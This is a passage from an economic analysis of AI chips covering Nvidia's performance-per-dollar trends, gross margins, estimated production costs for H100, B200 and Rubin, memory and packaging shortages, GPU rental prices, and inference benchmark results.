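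| Growth between quarters | All chips | Without the H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 to 2024 Q2 | 5% a year | 12% a year |
| 2024 Q2 to 2025 Q4 | 78% a year | 70% a year |

The earlier export versions, the A800 and H800, matter much less because in the data they have the same arithmetic speeds as the A100 and H100, at similar prices.

The fitted growth rate is 51% a year for the A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300 alone, without any custom, export-limited or competing chips. The mix of chips changed the timing of the rise but had little effect on its overall rate.

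### Performance per watt of the chips sold

The sales data also list each chip's power rating and, for Nvidia, go back to 2022, so they give a rough average for performance per watt that starts before ChatGPT's release. In the first quarter of 2022, when Nvidia's sales were all A100s, its chips delivered 0.55 times the H100's 8-bit performance per watt. Seven quarters later, when nearly all were H100s or H800s, they delivered 0.99 times. After another seven quarters, with Blackwell making up most of the total, they delivered 1.31 times.

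That is growth of 39% a year in the first period and 18% in the second. Crediting the GB300 with its extra 4-bit speed raises the second figure to about 36%. The first figure is too high as a baseline because the A100 was already almost two years old when the period began, and a full cycle would have taken longer. Even so, these sales show no sign of a sharp rise in performance per watt to match the one in performance per dollar, which again suggests that pricing explains a large part of the jump.

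### Whole systems from 2019 to early 2025

Customers need servers, networks and cooling as well as chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on about 500 large AI systems that began operating between 2019 and March 2025. They measured growth using the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started. The yearly growth rates, with 90% intervals, were:

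| | 16-bit | 8-bit (from July 2021) | Each system's fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 36% (29% to 42%) | 37% (29% to 45%) | 51% (43% to 60%) |
| Performance per watt | 34% (25% to 43%) | 26% (20% to 32%) | 51% (39% to 63%) |

The fastest format could be 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit. Unlike Total Processing Performance, this column counts each operation equally regardless of bit length, so part of its growth comes from shorter number formats.

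The 36% is the better figure to compare with the rate for chip purchases, which was 49% a year, or 40% without the GB300's extra 4-bit speed. The difference between 36% and 40% is far too small to show that improvement sped up. The two periods also overlap by more than two years, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison. More than three-quarters of the performance in the supercomputer dataset comes from H100s and H200s, and almost none from Blackwell, so the dataset mostly describes chips designed before the boom.

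Pilz and colleagues used reported costs where they could find them. Otherwise, they estimated a system's cost in 2025 dollars as:

cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of the server, 1.23 covers the network between servers, and 0.85 is a typical bulk discount. Together they add about 71% to the price of the chips. For power, the calculation multiplies the chips' power rating by 2.03 for other equipment, then by a factor for cooling and electrical losses that falls from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. An H100 rated at 700 watts therefore accounts for about 1,560 watts in a 2025 data center, including its share of other equipment, cooling and electrical losses.

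Most of these multipliers are the same for every system, so they raise the estimated cost and power without changing the growth rates. Better cooling and electrical equipment adds only about 2% a year to performance per watt. For systems without reported figures, the growth rates are therefore close to those of the chips inside them and would not reflect a change in the cost of the rest of the system.

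Blackwell did bring such a change. According to SemiAnalysis estimates cited in the methodology, the largest cloud companies paid about $23,700 per GPU for a complete H100 server by 2025, and at least $44,000 per GPU for a rack of 72 GB200s. A GB200 has 2.5 times the speed, so the complete system offers about 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Comparing only the chips, at the prices in the purchase analysis, gives 1.76 times. The rack includes connections among all 72 GPUs, while an H100 server connects eight, so buyers did get something for the extra money that peak speed leaves out. (The $23,700 is also less than the $26,000 that the purchase analysis assumes for the H100 alone, a sign of how uncertain these prices are.)

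Buildings add to the cost too. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt but leave it out of their own calculations. At that rate, the building costs about $18,000 for each H100 and, with the same multipliers, $37,000 for each GB300, which has twice the power rating. Performance per watt therefore affects performance per dollar when electricity and space are a large part of the bill.

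Coverage is the other main difference between the two studies. The supercomputer dataset contains 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, with under 4% of Google's TPUs and no H20s in the analysis. Leaving out the H20 avoids the dip it causes in the purchase data. Peak speed also undervalues the H20, which can move data to and from memory quickly and so performs about as well as an H100 on some workloads that involve running a finished model.

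### What changed in 2026

The purchase series stops at the end of 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete. Other evidence suggests that improvement from Nvidia's chips then stalled for at least half a year. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had not recognized any Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter. Until then, the GB300 was the best Nvidia chip a large buyer could get. Its score of 2.33 was almost the same as the average buyers had already reached, so Nvidia's chips could raise that average only slightly unless Nvidia cut its prices.

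The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, almost entirely because spending rose, while performance per dollar was flat. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar contributed more to growth than spending did, rising 81% while spending on the 24 chips rose 56%.

Custom chips probably raised average performance per dollar in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Their combined performance doubled, to that of two million H100s, as Google moved to more powerful chips. If each TPU cost about $12,000, as the TPU v7 does, the shipment cost $9.6 billion and offered 5.4 times the performance per dollar of an H100. If buyers also spent $60 billion on GB300s, for example, the combined average would be about 2.75 times that of an H100, compared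 with 2.33 times for the GB300s alone.

Future published estimates may show less of that gain. Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that future estimates will use the average price paid by all TPU customers. If outsiders pay more than Google does, measured performance per dollar would fall even though the chips are the same.

Rubin's $20 billion in sales in the quarter to October 2026 was a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue. Blackwell had about the same share of accelerator spending at the end of 2024, just as the steep rise in performance per dollar began. If Rubin is priced as generously as Blackwell was, the performance per dollar of purchased chips will probably rise steeply again in 2027, and a trend line ending that year will again look like an acceleration.

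## Production costs, margins and rental prices

A new chip can offer more performance per dollar because engineers made it better or because its maker took a smaller profit. To separate the two, it helps to write the price as

price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

If a chip costs $6,000 to make, a 60% margin gives a price of $15,000 and a 75% margin gives $24,000. That increase in margin raises the price by 60% and lowers performance per dollar by 37.5%, with no change in the chip. The effect is larger when margins are already high. Going from 60% to 65% adds 14% to the price, while going from 75% to 80% adds 25%.

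The formula also applies when suppliers charge Nvidia more. If Nvidia keeps its margin at 75%, each extra dollar of cost adds four dollars to the price. If it raises the price by only the extra dollar, its percentage margin falls. For example, if the cost of a chip that sells for $24,000 rises from $6,000 to $7,000 and Nvidia raises the price to $25,000, its margin drops from 75% to 72%.

### Nvidia's margin since 2020

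These are Nvidia's company-wide gross margins for the quarter that ends each October, from its quarterly results:

| Quarter to October | Gross margin | Price as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 63% | 2.7 |
| 2021 | 65% | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 54% | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 74% | 3.8 |
| 2024 | 75% | 4.0 |
| 2025 | 73% | 3.7 |
| 2026 | 75% | 4.0 |

The 2022 figure is a poor baseline because Nvidia wrote off about $700 million of inventory that quarter. Without the write-off, the margin would have been about 65%, the same as a year earlier. Compared with 2021, the latest margin implies prices 40% higher for the same production cost. Nearly all of that increase had happened by October 2023. Changes in Nvidia's overall margin can therefore help explain why performance per dollar was flat in 2023, but not why it rose steeply in 2025.

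A write-off also lowered Nvidia's margin in the first half of its fiscal 2026. The company reported 66.6% after a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips that it could no longer export to China. Adding most of that charge back gives a margin of about 71%.

Part of the long-run rise in Nvidia's margin probably comes from a change in what it sells. Data centers accounted for about 41% of its revenue in the October 2021 quarter and 93% five years later. If data-center products earned a 70% margin and everything else earned 55% in both years, that shift alone would have raised the company's overall margin from 61% to 69%.

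### What a chip costs to make

Nvidia does not publish production costs for individual chips, so outsiders have to estimate them by adding up the costs of the parts. *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* (Epoch AI) puts high-bandwidth memory at $2,900, packaging at $1,100 and the processor dies at under 15% of the total.

The dies are inexpensive because TSMC makes many of them on each wafer. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that 40% to 70% of the dies work, most likely 60%. About 62 dies of 800 square millimeters fit on a wafer. If 60% of them work, each working die costs about $460, and a B200 needs two.

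Failed packages add more to the cost of a B200 than the dies do. TSMC joins the dies to the memory, and if the resulting package fails its test, nobody can recover the parts. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages pass. At 80%, TSMC uses 1.25 sets of dies and memory for every good B200, which adds about $950. At 95%, the loss is $200. Better packaging yields can therefore cut the cost of a B200 by more than a tenth without any change to its design.

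The closest figure for the H100's production cost is the $3,480 that Epoch AI uses for the H200, which has the same processor but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. At $15 per gigabyte, the smaller memory saves about $900, so an H100 costs roughly $2,600 to make. This is consistent with Nvidia's write-down of $1.9 billion of H20s in 2025. Press reports put the number of chips at 600,000 to 700,000, which implies a cost of $2,700 to $3,200 each. The H20 is a slowed-down version of the H100 but has 96 gigabytes of memory, so it should cost slightly more to make.

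Rubin's cost is much less certain. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* reports that a "Superchip", which combines two Rubin GPUs with one Vera processor, costs $38,902 to produce, including $24,297 for memory. Most of the memory cost is for the Vera processor. Its low-power SOCAMM2 modules cost nearly $20,000, more than the HBM4, according to DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin成本拆解曝光 記憶體佔62%、SOCAMM2成本更勝HBM4* (2026). But the HBM4 costs $4,943 per GPU, so the memory total appears to include HBM4 for only one of the two GPUs.

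The Rubin column below instead uses Epoch AI's method for the B200, assuming two dies of the same size on $20,000 wafers, the same yields, and packaging that costs a third more than the B200's.

| Part | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $1,200 | $2,900 | $4,900 |
| Processor dies | $500 | $900 | $1,100 |
| Packaging | $400 | $1,100 | $1,500 |
| Failed packages and other parts | $500 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
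| **Total** | **$2,600** | **$6,400** | **$9,500** |

The breakdown of the H100's production cost is rougher than the total. The packaging figure assumes that about 30 packages fit on a $12,000 packaging wafer. Based on the Superchip estimate, Rubin could cost as much as $12,200 per GPU. That figure includes the cost of the HBM4 and half the cost of all the non-memory parts, including the Vera processor and the board, so it is probably too high for the GPU alone.

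### Performance per dollar of production cost

Dividing speed by production cost instead of price removes Nvidia's profit from the comparison. The H100 and B200 prices below are the launch prices used earlier. The Rubin price is the $55,000 that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge large cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*.

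| | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $34,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| Price as a multiple of production cost | 13.1 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar of price (billion FLOP/s) | 29 | 56 | 73 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar of cost (billion FLOP/s) | 381 | 352 | 421 |

The yearly growth rates are:

| Step | Per dollar of price, 16-bit | Per dollar of cost, 16-bit | Per dollar of price, 8-bit | Per dollar of cost, 8-bit |
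|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to B200 | +39% | −4% | +39% | −4% |
| B200 to Rubin | +15% | +10% | +76% | +69% |
| H100 to Rubin | +27% | +3% | +56% | +26% |

On these estimates, the B200 offered slightly less performance per dollar of production cost than the H100. It has 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit speed, but it needs twice the silicon, 2.4 times the memory and a more difficult packaging process. Buyers still got nearly twice as much performance per dollar because Nvidia roughly halved its markup.

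The exact decline is not reliable, because it depends on the derived cost of the H100. If the H100 cost as much as the H200, which is surely too high, performance per dollar of cost would have grown 11% a year, still far below 39%. Counting the B200's new 4-bit format raises the growth rate, because the B200 is about 4.5 times as fast at 4 bits as the H100 is at 8. At each chip's fastest format, performance per dollar of cost rose about 36% a year.

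With Rubin, by contrast, 8-bit performance per dollar of production cost grew 69% a year, or 48% if each GPU costs $12,200 to make. Much of this growth came from favoring low-bit circuits over 16-bit ones, but it is still an improvement in the product, not a result of pricing.

Whether either rate is faster than the earlier one depends on how production costs changed before the H100. Launch prices are a poor substitute for those costs, because a change in markup as large as the one between the H100 and B200 would be much larger than the difference between the earlier and later rates.

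The implied chip-level margins are about 92% for the H100, 84% for the B200 and 83% for Rubin, all well above Nvidia's overall margin of 75%. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins. It assumes a lower price for the B200, which gives a chip-level margin of about 80%. All of these margins are before research costs.

Production cost also depends on more than engineering, because it includes what TSMC and the memory makers charge, and shortages further up the supply chain can raise those prices.

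### Wafers, packaging and memory

Demand affected these suppliers at different times. Processor wafers depend least on AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 10% of the world's advanced logic capacity in 2025, and that Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than all four. But AI's share was rising, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* listed 3-nanometer wafers among the components in short supply by spring 2026.

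A 3-nanometer wafer costs about $20,000, compared with $17,500 for a 5-nanometer one. Epoch AI holds each price constant over time, so these figures can't be used to tell whether TSMC raised its prices during the boom. Rubin has 62% more transistors per die than Blackwell, so with equal yields, process research lowers the cost per transistor by about 30%. Because the dies are only about a seventh of a B200's cost, this saves about 4% of the cost of the whole chip.

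Packaging was the first serious shortage. The same four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC expanded that capacity from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. From the second quarter of 2025, the designers needed only 83% to 86% of it.

Packaging also became more expensive. Epoch AI puts the price of a packaging wafer at $12,000 for the older type, used for the H100, and $17,000 for the newer type, used for Blackwell. The newer type costs almost as much as a 5-nanometer processor wafer. Even so, Epoch AI found in a separate calculation that packaging's share of spending on AI chip components fell from 19% in early 2024 to 15% at the end of 2025, while memory's share rose from 52% to 63%.

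High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarce as the shortage of packaging capacity eased. The four designers took about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's annual share rose from 46% to 69%, partly because each new chip uses much more HBM. US restrictions on HBM exports to China also freed some supply for American designers.

HBM spending grew from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025, and much of that growth came from buying more memory rather than from higher prices. For the next generation of GPUs, Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*, reports that Bank of America expects HBM to cost $18.40 per gigabyte for Rubin, compared with $11.26 for Blackwell. A Rubin GPU has 1.5 times the memory of a B200, at 1.63 times the cost per gigabyte, so its HBM costs 2.45 times as much.

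Another bank, Bernstein, expects a much higher HBM4 price of $53 per gigabyte in 2027, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. At that price, the Rubin GPU in the table above would cost about $22,400 to make instead of $9,500, and its performance per dollar of production cost would fall by 58%. This would eliminate the entire 16-bit gain since the H100 and most of the 8-bit gain.

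Ordinary memory also became scarce. SemiAnalysis estimated that by early 2026 contract prices were heading for about four times their level a year earlier for low-power memory, and about five times for standard server memory. In June, TrendForce expected Nvidia to receive only about 60% of the low-power memory it needed. TrendForce also cited estimates by GF Securities, a Chinese broker, that this memory would cost about $1.2 million per Rubin rack in the original configuration and $586,000 in one with half as much.

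*Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia may respond to rising memory costs by building Rubin Ultra with stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve. This would remove a third of the chip's memory if each layer holds the same amount. The change would lower the chip's cost and raise its peak speed per dollar, but make it less useful to customers with large models.

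### The price of a Rubin rack

Most customers buy Rubin in a rack of 72 GPUs, and analysts disagree considerably about the price:

| Bank | Blackwell rack | Rubin rack | Memory in the Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | about $3 million | about $6 million | $382,000 (HBM only) |
| Morgan Stanley | about $4 million | $7.8 million | $2.0 million (apparently without HBM) |
| Bernstein | — | up to $9.1 million | $3.2 million |

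PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* makes clear that Morgan Stanley's figure is what cloud companies pay, so it already includes Nvidia's profit, though news stories often describe the banks' estimates as the cost to "build" a rack. The banks also compare different products, since Bank of America's Blackwell rack contains B200s and Morgan Stanley's contains the newer GB300s.

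Morgan Stanley expects spending on GPUs to rise from about $2.5 million to almost $4 million per rack, and spending on memory to rise from about $0.4 million to $2.0 million, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. Memory accounts for over 40% of the increase in the rack's price. Part of the extra memory spending buys more capacity, as low-power memory grows from 17 terabytes to 54 and the rack gains about $1 million of flash storage.

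Bernstein attributes Morgan Stanley's figure to old memory prices. It gets a similar total when it prices HBM4 at $16.60 per gigabyte. At $53, the rack's 20,736 gigabytes would cost about $755,000 more, but Bernstein's total is $1.3 million higher. If HBM4 were the only difference, Nvidia would be charging customers about $1.70 for each extra dollar it paid for memory.

The next table compares Rubin with the GB300 at these rack prices, taking Morgan Stanley's $4 million for the older rack.

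| Number format | Rubin's speed relative to the GB300 | Performance per dollar at $7.8 million | Performance per dollar at $9.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 times | −18% | −30% |
| 8-bit | 3.5 times | +79% | +54% |
| 4-bit | 2.3 times | +20% | +3% |

A customer who trains models in 8-bit arithmetic gets much more peak speed per dollar in either case. One who runs them in 4-bit arithmetic gets almost no more at Bernstein's price, even though the chip is more than twice as fast. These figures leave out the faster memory, which affects how much of the peak speed customers can use.

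Higher component prices have also raised total spending without adding capacity. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* notes that about $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion capital spending plan comes from higher component prices. Meta raised its 2026 capital spending range by $10 billion for the same reason. Using such budgets to measure how much computing power companies are adding would therefore overstate it.

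### Rents for chips that did not change

Since an H100 is as fast today as it was in 2023, a higher rent means customers are competing harder for each hour of computation or the owner's other costs have risen. Electricity, hosting and networking costs seldom change by 40% in a few months.

A falling rent is harder to interpret. It may mean that supply has caught up with demand, but better chips also normally lower the rent of older ones. When a chip twice as fast as the H100 is available to rent, customers will not pay more for two H100s than for one of the new chips.

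SemiAnalysis has two indexes of GPU rental prices. One covers one-year contracts and uses a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers. The firm gives the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and checks it against transactions, including some that it arranges itself. Arranging transactions gives the firm unusually good access to the market, but also a business interest in it. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the other index, an hourly weighted average of prices from clouds, marketplaces and resellers that gives more weight to the largest clouds. For the H100, this index also includes contract survey data.

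| Period | H100, one-year contract (per hour) | H100, composite index (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | — |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
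| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | — |

Measured at the middle of each range, the contract rent fell 44% from early 2023 to October 2025. A customer could then rent 79% more computation per dollar on the same chip, a gain of about 26% a year. By March 2026 the rent had risen 38%, so a dollar rented 28% less computation than five months earlier. The rent was still well below its early 2023 level.

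The composite index barely moved during that rise. SemiAnalysis explains that cloud companies usually keep the posted price of short-term rentals fixed for long periods and let the number of available chips vary. On-demand H100s had sold out by February. An index of posted prices can therefore stay flat while customers can't rent chips at those prices, so the contract index is the better guide for early 2026.

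Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, continues the story into November with a different sample. The index takes weekly public prices from many providers, finds each provider's monthly median, and then takes the median across providers. It excludes privately negotiated contracts, which cover most rentals. These were its on-demand prices in November 2026:

| Chip | Rent per hour | 16-bit computation per dollar (A100 = 1) |
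|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.94 | 1.00 |
| H100 | $3.92 | 1.57 |
| B200 | $7.99 | 1.75 |

The H100 figure is much higher than SemiAnalysis' contract rents from the spring, but on-demand customers normally pay more than contract customers, so the difference does not show that rents rose further. Sarı puts the median reserved price at $3.26.

At these rents, the B200 offers only about 11% more 16-bit computation per dollar than the H100, down from over 90% at launch prices. The advantage is larger using SemiAnalysis' composite index, which put the B200 at $3.68 an hour in April. That works out to about 70% more computation per dollar than the H100. But SemiAnalysis also reported some customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for interruptible use of a B200.

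Sarı's broader groups give some idea of the trend for the A100. The median price for chips released from 2020 to 2023, which include the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The median for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but this is weak evidence of a shortage because the B200 and B300 became widely available only after the comparison begins. Adding expensive chips to a group raises its median even if no individual price changes.

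### How computing became more expensive while chips improved

Before late 2025, most of the market expected Blackwell to push H100 rents down. Blackwell arrived in large numbers, but demand grew faster. SemiAnalysis attributes the growth mainly to AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, and to image and video generators. Labs also renewed contracts for their older chips, sometimes at the original rent, instead of releasing the chips to others.

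According to SemiAnalysis, when the memory shortage raised component costs, server makers raised their prices by much more. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned purchases because the expected return was too low. That kept new chips out of the rental market and pushed up rents for the chips already there.

Suppose that better and more numerous chips increase the supply of computation 2.5-fold in a year, while demand at the old price triples. Demand at that price is then 20% higher than supply. If a 1% increase in price reduces demand by 0.5%, the price has to rise by a factor of 1.2², or 44%, to balance the two. Chip improvement has limited the increase, but customers still pay more for each operation.

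This also explains why scarcity profits sometimes go to companies other than Nvidia. Nvidia's margin hardly changed in 2026, while H100 rents rose by more than a third. An H100 rented out 90% of the time brought in about $13,400 a year at October 2025 rents and $18,500 at March 2026 rents, before electricity and other costs. The extra $5,100 a year went to the cloud company that already owned the chip. Memory makers also gained, through higher prices for new systems.

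### Do high margins speed up progress?

Nvidia's profit is a cost to buyers, but high margins can also fund research, and they give other companies a reason to develop competing chips.

Nvidia's margin now brings in far more money than the company needs for research. In the quarter to July 2026, it earned a gross profit of $72.1 billion, spent $7.1 billion on research and returned about $26.0 billion to shareholders. In the next quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its total operating expenses of $9.2 billion.

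Nvidia could have charged lower prices and still had plenty of money for research. If it had sold the same products in the July quarter at a 65% margin, revenue would have been $68.8 billion instead of $96.2 billion. After all operating expenses, it would still have had about $36 billion, five times its research budget. The supply of skilled engineers, development time and management's judgment about which projects are worthwhile are therefore more likely than money to limit Nvidia's research. The argument that high margins were needed to fund research was stronger at the start of the boom, when Nvidia was much smaller.

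The argument that Nvidia's high margins encourage rivals is more convincing. If a chip costs $6,400 to make, Nvidia would sell it for $25,600 at a 75% margin. A cloud company that designs its own chip at the same production cost and pays a partner such as Broadcom a 60% margin would get it for $16,000, saving $9,600. On 500,000 chips, it would save $4.8 billion, enough to pay for a large design program. If Nvidia's margin were 65%, it would save only $1.1 billion. Google and Amazon began designing chips before the boom, but savings on this scale give them good reason to make many more.

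Competitors still need memory and packaging, and in 2025 Nvidia used 69% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 59% of CoWoS packaging capacity. A rival with an excellent design cannot sell many chips if Nvidia has already bought the supply. During a shortage, high prices may therefore do more to encourage memory makers to expand than to help new chip designers.

High margins can also weaken Nvidia's own incentive to improve its chips, because a better chip takes sales from existing products that are already very profitable. Economists call this the replacement effect, and newcomers don't face it because they have no existing sales to lose. It does not seem to have stopped Nvidia from releasing Rubin, presumably because customers short of electricity want better chips and Google, Amazon and AMD would supply them if Nvidia did not.

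Investment in new chips also depends more on expected profit than on current profit. A company that starts designing a chip now has to predict margins three or four years ahead, and it will invest less if it expects the shortage to end before then. Rivals that responded to Nvidia's 2023 jump in margins by designing a new architecture would have chips ready between 2026 and 2027, so buyers paid the higher prices for about three years before those chips could compete with Nvidia's.

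## Performance on real workloads

Peak speed per watt did not clearly improve faster after 2022. But customers use many of their accelerators to generate text, and peak speed is a poor guide to how much text a chip can generate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that performance gains in running AI models can be much larger than gains in FLOP/s. Peak figures may therefore miss some of the improvement that the investment paid for.

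### Why memory limits text generation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It processes the whole prompt at once, then generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers set in training) from memory again.

A model with 50 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 50 gigabytes. An H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads from memory, is 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs 15 milliseconds to read the weights. The 100 billion operations for one token take only 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth or storing the weights in 4 bits would nearly double its output, while doubling its FLOP/s would barely increase it.

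A chip can also serve many users at once, reading the weights once for everyone's next token. But each conversation has its own cache of results from earlier tokens, and the chip has to read that too. The time for one step is roughly

*t* = max(2*NB* / *F*, (*Nb* + *BK*) / *W*)

where *N* is the number of weights, *B* the number of users, *F* the chip's FLOP/s, *b* the bytes per weight, *K* the size of each user's cache and *W* the memory bandwidth. With negligible caches, an H100 needs about 300 users before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. With long conversations, each added user also adds a large cache to read, so memory may remain the limit however many users there are.

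AI agents have very long conversations. Nvidia (2026) reports that in the coding and business sessions of one recent benchmark, the median length grew from about 30,000 tokens at the model's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that how much arithmetic agents need relative to memory speed and size varies substantially with the model and the task. No single number can therefore rank chips for every use.

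Memory size matters as well as speed. *AgentX*, a SemiAnalysis article (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), compared servers with B200 and B300 chips running the same model. The B300 has 50% more memory, but its server held caches for nearly twice as many tokens (43 million, compared with 22 million), because the model's weights take up the same space on both and all the extra memory goes to caches. With 384 sessions running, the B300 server read 91% of the earlier text from its fast memory, while the B200 server read 73% with 196 sessions and fetched most of the rest from slower memory.

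The largest models do not fit on one chip. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) calculate in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, fills about six Rubin chips at just over 4 bits per weight. Rubin can compress weights to about 3 bits each, which would cut this to four chips. The chip converts them to 8 bits before multiplying, so the compression does not raise its peak speed.

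### Rack-scale systems

Fast links among 72 chips in a rack, instead of eight in a server, matter most for "mixture-of-experts" models. These models divide their weights into many parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Spreading the experts over more chips means each chip stores and reads fewer weights and has more room for caches. But the chips then have to exchange data throughout the calculation, and slow links would cancel the gain.

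Racks don't always generate the most text per dollar. Quilici and colleagues found that eight-chip B200 and B300 servers did better with the model MiniMax M3. The software that directs requests to chips could become a bottleneck, and nobody had yet tuned the code for running this model across many chips.

The 72-chip rack is a plausible early result of the boom, because companies can redesign racks faster than chips. But the idea predates the boom, since Nvidia announced in March 2022 that its switches could link up to 256 H100s. Like the introduction of tensor cores, the jump from eight chips to 72 was a one-time gain in performance, and Rubin's rack still has 72 chips.

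### Epoch AI's index

Jason Li of Epoch AI has developed an Inference Performance Index to capture such gains. ("Inference" means running a finished model.) Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* compares chips by their FLOP/s, their memory and the links between chips, so a chip with faster memory can score higher even if its peak FLOP/s is unchanged.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with sales data to estimate how much agent work all the AI chips sold to date could do. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li expects the pace to slow.

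Both figures include growth in the number of chips. Dividing one by the other removes that growth and leaves a 77% rise in agent capacity per unit of 8-bit computing across old and new chips together. The year's new chips added 160% to the 8-bit computing available at the start of the year and 360% to the agent capacity, so they had 2.25 times as much agent capacity per unit of 8-bit computing as the average older chip.

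Growth in output per chip is harder to separate from growth in the number of chips. If the older chips were all H100s and the new ones all had 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, as the GB200 does, the number of chips would have grown by a factor of 1.6 and average output per chip by a factor of 2.8. But many Blackwell chips were already in use by mid-2025, so the number of chips probably grew more than this and output per chip less.

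These results show a large gain in the average installed chip that 8-bit FLOP/s did not capture. But much of that gain came from replacing Hopper with Blackwell, as in the purchase data. The results also cover only one year's growth, so they can't be compared with an earlier year to tell whether progress sped up.

### Benchmark results

Two groups run the main public benchmarks. The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf, in which companies submit their own results for others to check. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, which it describes as independent and vendor neutral in *About InferenceX*. The newest part of InferenceX, AgentX, replays recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code.

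Nvidia published per-chip results for the model DeepSeek-R1 in a 2025 MLPerf round. In the "offline" test, all requests are available at the start. In the "server" test, they arrive over time and the system has to respond quickly. MLCommons had not verified the H200 figures. The last four rows show the results divided by the chips' power ratings (700, 1,200 and 1,400 watts) and by the 2025 prices in Epoch AI's sales data.

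| | H200 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, tokens per second | 1,253 | 4,024 | 5,842 |
| Server, tokens per second | 556 | 2,327 | 2,907 |
| Offline per watt (H200 = 1) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Server per watt (H200 = 1) | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Offline per dollar (H200 = 1) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Server per dollar (H200 = 1) | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The measured gain per dollar is 20% to 35% larger than the GB300's 2.3-fold lead over the H100 in Epoch AI's peak figures, so the peak figures modestly understate the improvement here.

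The yearly rate depends on the starting date. Counting from the first H100 systems in October 2022, performance per watt grew 33% to 38% a year, no faster than peak 8-bit performance per watt grew from the A100 to the H100. This rate is somewhat too low because the H200 has better memory than the H100. Counting from the H200's release in 2024 would more than double the rate.

Gains are much larger on agent workloads. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 did 12 times as much work per dollar as the H100 when running the model Qwen3.5. Memory probably explains much of the difference. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory, and the model's 397 billion weights take up about 400 gigabytes at 8 bits. Eight B300s have about 2,300 gigabytes, and the same weights take up only about 220 at 4 bits, which leaves nearly nine times as much room for caches.

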